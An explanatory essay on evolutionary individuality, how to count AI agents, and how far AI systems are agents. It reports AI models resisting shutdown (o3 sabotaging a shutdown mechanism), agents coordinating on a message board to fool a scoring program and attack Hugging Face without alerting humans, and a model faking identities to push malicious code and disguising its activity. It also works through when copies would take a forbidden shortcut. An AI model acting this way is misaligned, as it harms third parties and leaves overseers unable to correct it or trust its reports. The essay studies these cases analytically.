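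Selection among groups therefore overcame the green cells' advantage within each group. But the experimenters did all the copying, so the red and green cells hadn't become one individual. Rainey expects that further selection would favour cells whose interactions keep the mixture stable. He cites mathematical models in which this happens and new communities keep resembling their parents after the outside selection stops.

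### A device for every child

Rainey thinks a society could do for people and AI what the wells did for the bacteria. A law would require everyone to have a personal AI device, and parents would have to copy its contents onto the device they gave their child. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The devices would vary too, because each would adapt to its user, and children would inherit devices like their parents'. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combinations, without anyone having to put anything into human DNA.

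Parents already do a little of this when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. The devices would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection would soon make people depend on them too. He suggests that copying from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria. He also worries that a government or a religious group could tamper with what parents pass on. Rainey argues that AI devices differ from hammers, which families have handed down for centuries without merging with them, because an AI device can learn from its owner and respond to her.

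The beetle example points to a more serious problem. Inheritance kept the microbes helpful only while infection was rare, and software now spreads mostly in ways that resemble infection. A company can update millions of phones overnight, whereas a human generation takes decades. A feature that keeps users subscribed will spread whether or not it helps them raise a family. To align the device's spread with its user's reproduction, the law would also have to stop most downloads and updates, and few people would want a phone limited to the software they inherited.

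Even if the law worked, the combination might not pursue what the human wants. Selection would favour whatever led to more surviving children. Devices that persuaded their users to have five children could displace devices that helped them have the two they wanted.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, another evolutionary biologist, proposed a different arrangement in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). A single AI system, spread throughout society, would persist without reproducing, coordinate people and modify its own code in response to feedback. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, people would reproduce and supply energy, and the AI system would be the centre for information. The early signs listed in the summary include AI's influence on whom people meet, which jobs they get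 and how they are educated.

Such a system could well affect who has children. But a whole made up of all humanity and one AI system would have no offspring and no rivals, so natural selection could not act on it. Rainey largely concedes this in his 2026 article. He writes that a persistent AI system can change the conditions under which people evolve and push selection towards combinations of people and AI, but stays mostly outside full evolutionary individuality unless the combination itself reproduces. He considers two ways this could happen. AI systems could start to replicate by themselves and form partnerships with people, or children could inherit AI systems from their parents, as in his earlier proposal.

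The same article suggests that businesses might reach this point sooner. A firm could store its routines, training and ways of making decisions in an AI system and copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit staff. If the new firms resembled the old ones and competed with them, selection could act on firms made of people and software together. This is easier to imagine than the inherited device, because a firm can open a new site in months. But the staff could still resign and choose whether to have children, so they would keep far more independence than a mitochondrion has.

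Rainey warns that people might not be in charge if they merged with AI. When the ancient archaeon and bacterium merged, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that people would take the nucleus's role just because they made the AI. In 2023, Rainey described transitions between people and AI as "imminently realizable", but in 2026 he called the analysis speculative.

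### Are people already parts of something larger?

Some researchers think that human societies have been turning into evolutionary individuals for thousands of years. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, traces three trends over the past 12,000 years. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. The number of occupations rose from between two and four in the Stone Age to several thousand today. People also lost the ability to leave society and survive in small groups, as bands of hunter-gatherers sometimes could. Carmel found similar trends in the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies, and proposes that human society is going through the same kind of transition.

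His paper appeared in a collection on the question. In its introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the field largely speculative and give the last word to a sceptic, Daniel McShea. McShea points out that people can change occupations and belong to many overlapping groups, whereas a cell belongs to one body. He also argues that parts become simpler after a transition, as mitochondria did when they lost their genes, and that there is little sign of this in people.

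Another of McShea's reasons is that societies mostly succeed by lasting or growing, and rarely, if ever, by reproducing. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this the most important objection. An empire can grow by conquering its neighbour, or last for a thousand years, without having offspring. Rainey agrees that societies don't produce daughter societies the way beehives produce daughter hives, and he compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

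Nejad Kourki's objection also weakens any argument based on our growing dependence on AI. A city might starve if its software failed, just as it might if its farmers stopped work. The city's people and software would be inseparable in Carmel's sense, but they would still not reproduce as a unit.

Shi (2026) adds, in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, that even if a person and an AI system became one evolutionary individual, they might not become one *cognitive* individual, which requires shared representations that both can use and revise over time. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, people use AI as a tool and could drop it without changing how they think. At the second, which is already common, AI helps them to organise information. At the third, which is emerging, each partner responds to the other in stable routines. At the fourth, a system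 of agents and people could keep shared records that affect what each does later. At the fifth, the person and the AI would jointly maintain memories of events and use them across many kinds of task, in line with the person's goals and values. Shi considers this level "not established".

One could look for the shared memory that Shi has in mind in the programmer's work. Suppose her coding agent keeps notes on why they chose a certain database. She corrects the notes, and months later the notes change how she remembers the decision. If she then relies on that memory to plan a different product or settle an argument with a customer, she and the software have some of this shared memory. If she only looks up the notes when the database breaks, the notes are closer to ordinary records.

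Shi admits that judging cognition by representations is a theoretical choice, and someone who defines agency by self-maintenance would choose differently. But the distinction between evolving as a unit and sharing a goal is useful on any definition. A woman and her inherited device could evolve as a unit even while she was trying to sleep and the device was trying to keep her awake. Two friends who plan a journey together can share a goal even if they never have a child.

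### Robots among cockroaches

Animals and machines have already made some decisions together. In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices* (2007), Halloy, Sempo and colleagues put small robots among American cockroaches in a circular arena one metre across, with two shelters that could each hold the whole group. Cockroaches wander at random but rest longer in a shelter if it is dark or if others are there, so most of the group usually ends up in one place without a leader.

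The researchers programmed the robots to follow the same rules and wrapped them in filter paper that carried the cockroaches' scent. Tests with unscented robots confirmed that the scent was important for the cockroaches to accept them. The main experiments compared groups of 16 cockroaches with mixed groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots, with 30 trials for each.

When the two shelters were equally dark, the mixed groups clearly chose one in 28 of 30 trials, much as cockroaches alone did. Halloy and colleagues then made one shelter lighter and reprogrammed the robots to prefer it. Groups of cockroaches alone settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the lighter one in only 27 per cent of those cases. The mixed groups chose the lighter shelter 61 per cent of the time, so the four robots had reversed the usual preference even though the cockroaches outnumbered them three to one.

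In the other 39 per cent of cases, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark shelter. This is the best evidence that the robots took part in the group's decision rather than merely luring the cockroaches. A lamp above the dark shelter might also have driven the cockroaches out, but they couldn't have changed what the lamp did. A comparison using the same unequal shelters and four robots that preferred the dark would have let the researchers separate the effect of the robots' preference from the effect of replacing four cockroaches with machines.

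Influence in both directions seems to help in other species too. In *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019) found that a robotic lure fit in better with a group of zebrafish when it sometimes went along with the group and sometimes went against it. In the ASSISI project, described in *Constructing living buildings*, robots lived among animals such as fish and honeybees and passed information between separate habitats, so one group of animals could affect another that it never met. *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research* notes that such studies are rare and usually involve only one robot or a few, so it isn't known how well the results would apply to large groups.

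The robots had no offspring, so they couldn't gain or lose in the biologist's sense, and their relationship with the cockroaches doesn't fit mutualism, parasitism or competition. Yet we can treat the 16 cockroaches and robots as a single decision-maker when asking which shelter the group will choose. The group's preference depends on how many robots there are and how they are programmed. A group can therefore act as one for a short time without shared reproduction.

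Shared reproduction helps explain why some groups keep acting as one when conditions change. A mutation that makes a liver cell less useful to the body usually reduces the chance that the cell's genes reach the next generation. Nothing similar ties the robots to the cockroaches. One line of new code could send the robots into the light, and they would be no worse off if every cockroach followed them and dried out. Other arrangements, such as the common owner of the two kiosks, can also hold a group together, but only as long as somebody maintains them.

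The programmer and her coding agent are like the cockroaches and robots, because each changes what the other does and they have no descendants in common. How many copies of the software run depends largely on how many customers pay its developer. The programmer and the developer both gain if customers stay because the code works, but the software can also spread while her program gets worse if customers stay because nobody else can follow the code it writes.

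## How many agents are there in a language-model system?

Suppose a programmer asks her coding agent to rebuild an online shop. The software starts twelve copies of the same model, gives each a different part of the shop, and closes most of them within the hour. "The agent" could mean the product she pays for, one of the twelve running processes, or the single trained network behind them, which thousands of other customers are using at the same time. Anyone who asks whether the agent has a goal must first say which of these they mean.

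### Six candidates

The *weights* are the billions of numbers in the network that training adjusts, and they do nothing until a computer runs them. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own task. A *conversation* is the text that an instance reads and adds to. It can outlast the instance, because a provider can save the text and load it later on different chips. The *character* is the personality that comes across in the text, such as the polite assistant that most companies train their models to present. The *model with its tools and memory* also includes the program that runs the model in a loop, the files where it keeps notes, and its permissions. A *swarm* is a group of instances, possibly of different models, that work together.

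People are easy to count because each has one body, which can't split in two or merge with another. Engineers can copy, merge, edit and delete all six candidates, with different results.

| Candidate | Copying | Merging | Editing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The networks stay identical until someone trains one further | Averaging two closely related networks often gives one that works | Changes every later conversation | Ends the model only if no other copy exists |
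| Instance | The copies start alike and drift apart | One can only read what the other wrote | New instructions change its task | Ends the process, but its text may remain |
| Conversation | Two branches share the same past | A user can paste one into the other | Changes what the model can refer back to | Loses whatever only that text recorded |
| Character | Can appear in any number of conversations | Two personalities can blend | A few lines of instructions may be enough | Anyone who has the instructions can revive it |
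| Model with tools and memory | Copies may compete for the same files | They can pool their notes | New weights can work from old notes | Ends it unless there is a backup |
| Swarm | More workers, and perhaps duplicated work | Two groups can share one channel | Members can change while the plan stays | Losing one member rarely ends it |

Suppose the provider replaces the weights over a weekend and leaves the notes unchanged. The programmer then has a new agent on Monday if she counts by weights, but still has Friday's agent if she counts by notes. If the agent agreed on Friday to leave the customer database alone, the notes are the better guide to whether it will do so, while the weights better predict whether it will still misread dates.

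### When one becomes two

Copying an agent raises a problem that philosophers know from thought experiments about people who split in two. An engineer pauses the coding agent at noon, copies its weights, conversation and notes, and starts both copies. One builds the checkout and the other builds the search page. Both have the same record of the morning, so neither has a better claim to be the agent that was working then. But they can't both be that agent, because then they would be the same agent as each other, and by evening only one has a record of how the checkout works.

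The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1976 that in such cases there were two all along, which shared everything until the split. This avoids the contradiction, but it means nobody could count the agents at eleven o'clock without knowing what the engineer would do at noon. Derek Parfit thought it didn't much matter which one was the original, only how much of the earlier psychology continued. Parfit's approach is more useful for software, because the programmer can find out which copy has the database password, which has read her agreement, and what each is now trying to do, without choosing an original.

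### The character and what plays it

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot plays a character, and that people should hesitate to attribute the character's wishes to the system. In one example, a user plays twenty questions with a model, which claims to have thought of an object. When she gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If she makes it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits. A person who had picked an object would name the same one each time. Until the final reply, the model's answers were consistent with several characters, each with a different object in mind.

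This example applies less well to newer systems that reason in writing before they answer, because they can write down an object and stick to it. A coding agent that keeps its plan in a file has similarly committed itself to that plan.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers tries to identify what has the beliefs and desires that a user attributes to a chatbot. The trained model is a poor candidate because it takes part in many conversations at once and seems to want different things in each. A particular chip is also a poor candidate because a single conversation can move between many chips. Chalmers favours an entity that lasts through the conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which need only fit the entity's behaviour.

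This works well for a coding agent that pursues one task all day, but a conversation can contain several characters. Suppose a user asks for a scene between a burglar and a policeman. The characters have opposite goals, and neither goal helps predict what the system will do when the user asks it to correct the spelling. The goal of following her instructions predicts both the scene and the corrections, so that is the goal to attribute to the conversation.

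### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will need to count AI systems too. In its opening story, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to controlling the one that approved the route.

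Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need. *Thin identity* ties an AI system's act to a human being, such as its user or developer, much as banking rules tie each payment to a known customer. *Thick identity* picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They think law will need both, because people often can't predict or supervise what their AI systems do. They compare this to a supermarket employee going on a murderous rampage, where punishing only the supermarket would give the employee no reason to stop.

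They explain thick identity with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose both are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

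The example of the twins shows that the right count depends on what each party cares about, which is hard to establish for AI systems. Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties. In a *swarm*, it is unclear where one set of beliefs and desires stops and the next begins. *Models from different companies* can work together so closely that they seem to be one agent. A long-lived agent may gradually replace all its parts, like the *ship of Theseus*. *Rapid creation and destruction* makes it hard to find one rule for all instances, since some last for seconds and others for years. *Copying* can transfer all or only some of an agent's memory. *Observation is limited* because nobody can yet read goals directly from the weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

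### "That it be done" or "that I do it"

A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend gets there. Philosophers call a goal like hers *indexical*, because it refers to the person who has it. A coding agent's goal might be for the login bug to be fixed, or to be the one that fixes it. These two goals predict the same behaviour as long as nothing else could fix the bug.

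They come apart when somebody threatens to switch the agent off. Suppose that an instance could gain 10 units of progress towards its goal by taking a forbidden shortcut. There is a 50 per cent chance that its developer will notice and shut it down, which would cost it 30 units of later progress. If other copies would achieve a fraction $r$ of that progress anyway, and their success counts towards its goal, then its expected loss is

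$$0.5\times 30\times(1-r)$$

With no other copies, $r$ is 0 and the expected loss is 15, so the instance does better by obeying. If $r$ is 0.9, the expected loss is 1.5, so it does better by taking the shortcut. A threat that would deter a lone agent may therefore fail to deter one of a thousand copies.

Whether a copy's success satisfies an instance's goal depends on the goal and on what the instance treats as itself. An instance that just wants a job done would let a copy take over, and an instance that wants to do the job itself but regards every copy as itself would do so just as readily. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering to hand the job to an equally good model from another company, because only the instance that just wants the job done should accept.

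Arbel and colleagues infer from experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt included statements that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Concern for copies is a possible explanation, but the added statements also described the shutdown as permanent and made the situation more like a story about a machine that fights for its life. Researchers could check by comparing this prompt with one that describes the shutdown as equally permanent but mentions other running copies.

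Developers already make decisions that depend on how agents are counted. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will have the desired effect only if the weights are the right unit for counting agents. Preserving the weights offers nothing to an agent whose goals belong to a particular conversation or swarm.

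### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid most of these puzzles by creating a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and people would own it and have to disclose their ownership, which provides thin identity. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and an act would legally count as the company's only if it carried a valid signature. The manager could also give other instances limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. A bank would check an instance's permission and wouldn't need to know whether it was the same agent the bank had dealt with the day before.

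Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone designing it. AI systems need computing power to pursue their goals, and the company's money would pay for it. Managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, and to monitor the rest. Companies that trusted the wrong systems would waste their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to act as agents with coherent goals, and to obey the law to protect their assets.

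The argument from incentives assumes that managers can tell which systems share their goals. People can't yet do this reliably, and an AI manager would also have to rely mostly on behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite evidence that language models can report some of their own goals, but a disloyal instance could misreport its own.

Selection may not be strong enough to make up for this. It removes companies that run out of money, but a firm with feuding departments can last for decades if its customers have no better alternative. Natural selection has acted on honeybee colonies for millions of years, yet a few workers still lay their own eggs. Selection would also favour whichever goals brought in the most money and computing power, which might not be the goals the owner intended.

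Even a perfectly coherent company might break the law. Suppose that an A-corp has $100,000 and could make $300,000 from a fraud, with a 50 per cent chance that a court will take everything it has. Its expected gain is

$$0.5\times 300{,}000-0.5\times 100{,}000=100{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Higher damages wouldn't change this, because the company has nothing more to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose that the owners' liability normally be limited to what they had invested, but note that courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital.

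Copies cause a further problem. Suppose thousands of A-corps used the same model, and its instances cared equally about one another's success. If a court bankrupted one company, the others would carry on towards the same goal, like the twins who are happy as long as either succeeds. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal can govern such models if all the copies are in one A-corp. They expect the cost of registering and funding new companies to discourage AI systems from spreading across many A-corps. But the model's human customers would still set up separate companies, because they wouldn't want to share their money with strangers.

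### The agents on the message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another. The fullest account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers wrote after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

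The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They believed the program would check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to fool it, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. METR looked at 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Many had more than one motive. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the researchers didn't have time to check its work in detail.

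The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. They developed rules about who owned which work, when others should hold off, and how to veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored a copy, and the responsible agent later thanked it. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. Some agents accidentally undid one another's work.

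After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 agents published digital keys so that others could check who had signed a message. An A-corp would identify itself in a similar way. In both cases, a valid signature shows who sent an instruction, but not whether the sender shares the recipient's goals.

A few agents dissented. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested the plan complied. But many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

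### One, 700 or 1,200?

The counts of 700 and 1,200 use the same unit, an instance with its own task and budget. They differ only because some of the agents that used the board didn't join the attack. To get a count of one, the unit would have to be the group that formed around the board. Counting by weights gives two, because about 95 per cent of the attackers ran an internal research model and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The same weights were also running in many agents that never found the board.

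Treating that group as one agent that wants to beat the test predicts much of its behaviour. More than 90 per cent of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. METR saw no sign of agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use.

These sacrifices are weaker evidence than they seem. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a large budget hesitated until others pressed it, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent with almost nothing to lose can help the others even if it cares most about its own task. Another agent had proposed one of the risky experiments but cancelled its attempt when it decided the danger to its task was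 too great. Both decisions make sense if we count 1,200 agents, most of which put their own tasks first but also cared somewhat about the others.

The agents might also have behaved alike without forming a group agent. They had similar weights and similar tasks, and one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some situations. But these agents changed their plans because of what others had written, unlike a thousand thermostats that all turn on the heating on a cold evening. Hundreds switched to the attack after one posted a discovery. METR warns that it may have exaggerated the coordination, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records.

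Even the count of 1,200 depends on how one treats memory. About ten hours after one agent had set up the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It chose a name to distinguish itself from the first, received the first agent's notes and took over much of the research. Someone who counts by goals and notes could call this one agent continuing in a new instance. METR counts two, and the first kept running for a while after the handover. Some of the agents' computers also reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. An agent could then find its own messages and have no record of writing them.

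The number of agents hardly matters for thin identity, because OpenAI launched them all. It matters more to an engineer who wants to stop such an attack. Shutting down one instance would remove one worker, but others could use its notes. Retraining the model would change how every later instance behaves, including those that would never have taken part. Closing the board would make it much harder for the agents to work together, but each would still have an impossible task and a reason to cheat.

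## How far are present AI systems agents?

The AI systems on the message board made plans, divided up work and vetoed one another's proposals, but OpenAI had started each of them and set its task. Calling them either "agents" or "not agents" leaves out part of this. Many researchers have therefore stopped asking for a yes or no and instead build a profile of each AI system by rating it separately on several dimensions.

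### Profiles

Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. A driverless taxi can illustrate them:

1. *Representation*: it detects the road, its own speed and the manoeuvres open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness*: it has a destination and uses its resources to get there.
3. *Expectation*: it estimates how good the result of each manoeuvre would be.
4. *Decision-making*: it selects and starts a manoeuvre on the basis of those estimates.
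5. *Planning and self-monitoring*: it works out a route and follows it over time.
6. *Learning*: it revises its estimates when a manoeuvre turns out differently from what it expected.
7. *Autonomy*: it does all this more or less without outside control.

The capacities depend on one another. The taxi, for example, couldn't learn from a surprise if it had expected nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up ranks low on these capacities, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent. Programs that only recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins don't usually count, because they do nothing except give an answer.

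In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment), goal complexity and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). They give a Waymo driverless car 2 for generality and 4 for each of the other dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for each of the others when it has tools such as a browser.

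Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, explains when such ratings show that one system is more of an agent than another. The first system must score at least as high as the second on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is more of an agent than AlphaGo, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate at 3, 1, 2 and 1. The rule doesn't rank Claude against the car, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Adding up the scores would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but this assumes that a point for generality is worth exactly as much as a point for efficacy.

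The table rates the five test cases on Dung's five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons) and on generality. An asterisk marks a rating that rests on judgement and that none of these authors has given. The bacterium's unmarked ratings follow Dung. The coding agent's follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, using its goal complexity rating for planning. A coding agent from 2026 might deserve higher ratings.

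| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low* | Low* | Low* | None* | None* | Low* |
| Bacterium | Low | Low | Low | None | None | Low* |
| Honeybee colony | High* | High* | Medium* | Low* | None* | Low* |
| Coding agent | Medium* | Medium | Medium | High | Disputed* | Medium |
| Person with coding agent | High* | High* | High* | High* | High* | High* |

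The thermostat and the bacterium have the same profile because none of these dimensions measures whether a system maintains itself. The person in the last row would get nearly the same ratings without her software, so that row doesn't show that the two are one agent.

The ratings are also rough. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rules, a small effect on the physical world gets a 3 for efficacy, so a thermostat would get the same efficacy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The thermostat's rating in the table is lower because it can change only one thing.

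Even with a profile, someone still has to decide whether a system has a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal isn't an agent, and Dung thinks a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score on any other dimension. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have goals.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Dretske's view that agents must have learned to act on what their inner states indicate, and argues that this requires too little. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, meets Dretske's conditions even though it isn't trying to bring anything about. During training, a certain pattern of activity inside it comes to accompany pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation the program learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs.

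Butlin attributes the difference to how systems learn. AlexNet's trainers used *supervised learning*. They gave it the correct label after each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A system that learns by reinforcement gets only a reward, not the correct answer, and its actions partly determine the situation it faces next. It may therefore have to do something unrewarding now to reach a better position later. Butlin describes a learning process that can take this later benefit into account as sensitive to *instrumental value*, and treats this sensitivity as a condition of agency.

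One method of this kind, Q-learning, corrects the system's estimates after every action by using the error

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the reward it has just received. $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

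Suppose a player in a video game can take a coin, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which scores nothing but opens a chest worth 10. A program starts with all its estimates at 0, uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, and corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it takes the key and opens the chest, the error for the key is 0 and the error for the chest is 10, so its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The second time, the error for the key is $0+0.9\times 5-0=4.5$, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. This is more than the coin is worth, so the program now prefers the key, even though taking the key has never scored a point.

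Butlin counts such a program as an agent, even after engineers freeze its policy, because its actions still result from this learning. A second program trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's moves would not be an agent, in Butlin's view, even if it played identically.

This is the most disputable part of the account, because someone who only wants to predict the next move gains nothing by knowing whether the original or the copy is playing. History can still be useful evidence, since a copy that has seen a limited number of games may fail in positions that the original had to cope with during training. But Butlin also excludes a perfect copy, which has no such weakness. His reason is that a system's history determines what counts as success for it. The original does badly when it misses the chest, whereas the copy does badly only when it fails to match its examples.

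### A model that only predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. Butlin argues that a model at this stage isn't an agent, because its guesses don't affect its later inputs. Training compares each guess with the word the human author wrote, and the text then continues as written. The model could therefore never learn, for example, to steer the text into a nursery rhyme to make its later guesses easier.

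Dung disagrees, and says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex model of this kind is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. The nursery rhyme is a problem for this view, since a system with that goal would prefer easy texts when it had the chance. Dung also says that a pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state, and the same seems true of a model that only predicts the next word. Butlin is therefore more persuasive about this first stage. The model can continue a speech by a villain who wants to rule the world without having that goal itself.

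Most developers then train the model further. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT, an early assistant, to give replies that people rated highly. Such a model reads the words it has already written before it writes the next one, and the rating applies to the whole reply, so the model can learn to write a word because of what that word leads to. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems and gives the example of a model solving a puzzle about how many sisters Julia's brother has. The model first works out that there are three girls in the family, which is useful because it leads to the answer.

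The case is clearer if developers train a coding agent on whole tasks and reward it for working software. Opening an error log doesn't fix anything, but it may show the agent where the fault is, so the log has the same role as the key in the video game. Supporters of the biological account object that machines borrow their goals from people. That may be true, but Butlin's test requires only that a system has learned to act for the sake of later results.

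Engineers can also put a model that has only learned to predict text into a loop with tools. Its output then changes files, which become its next input. On Dung's account, the model becomes more of an agent, because it no longer needs a person to prompt every step or carry out its suggestions. Butlin's conclusion wouldn't change, because the model still hasn't learned from the effects of its actions.

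*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a test that depends less on how a system learned. It defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it took different actions. The video-game program fails this test because it stores how good each action is but not what the action leads to. A coding agent seems to pass if it works out that renaming a function would break the payment page, and leaves the function alone. Chai and Railton think language models' ability to reason about such "what if" questions is still fairly shallow.

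Acting for reasons is the hardest of Dung's dimensions to satisfy. Butlin argues that a system acts for reasons if it uses a learned model to compare the outcomes of its actions. Dung replies that this is only an advanced way of pursuing goals, and suggests that acting for reasons in the full sense may also require having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. A coding agent can write out its reasons and change them when the user objects. The table lists acting for reasons as disputed because the written reasons may not determine the agent's actions.

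### How long and how independently they work

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals from how long people would need for the tasks it can complete. METR uses a measure of this kind, called a time horizon. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means METR estimates that the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

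The 16 hours are a person's working time, not the model's, and they don't mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone for that long. Suppose a project has five such tasks, each building on the one before. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success at each task would have a $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent, chance of completing the project unaided. If a person checked every result and had the model retry each failed task, it would eventually finish, after about ten attempts on average, provided that a failed attempt didn't make the next one less likely to succeed.

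The evidence on how independently systems act is more anecdotal. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, before its release. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that the model pursued goals nobody had programmed as means to its programmed goal. Like the key in the video game, the fake identities were useful only for what they might lead to. But a single episode doesn't show how often the model would do this, or how long it could keep going without people.

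### Ability, permission and agency

A capable system may have less autonomy than a simple one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can therefore change an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools.

Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user. A programmer who acts as an *operator* plans the work herself and asks the software for help, for instance to complete a line of code. As a *collaborator*, she divides the tasks with the software and can take over any of them. As a *consultant*, she leaves the planning and the work to the software and answers its questions about what she wants. At the two highest levels of autonomy, she is an *approver* or just an *observer*.

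Feng and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" can mean any impetus to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency in this sense. But it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background of an application and does thousands of calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

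Chai and Railton, Dung, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel all treat autonomy as part of agency instead. If autonomy included permission, a programmer could make her software less of an agent by selecting "ask before every edit". That seems wrong. A junior doctor is no less of an agent when a senior colleague has to sign her prescriptions. It is better to count the *ability* to work unaided as part of agency and to describe permission separately. Permission also doesn't determine what a system will do. For example, OpenAI had meant the agents on the message board to work alone.

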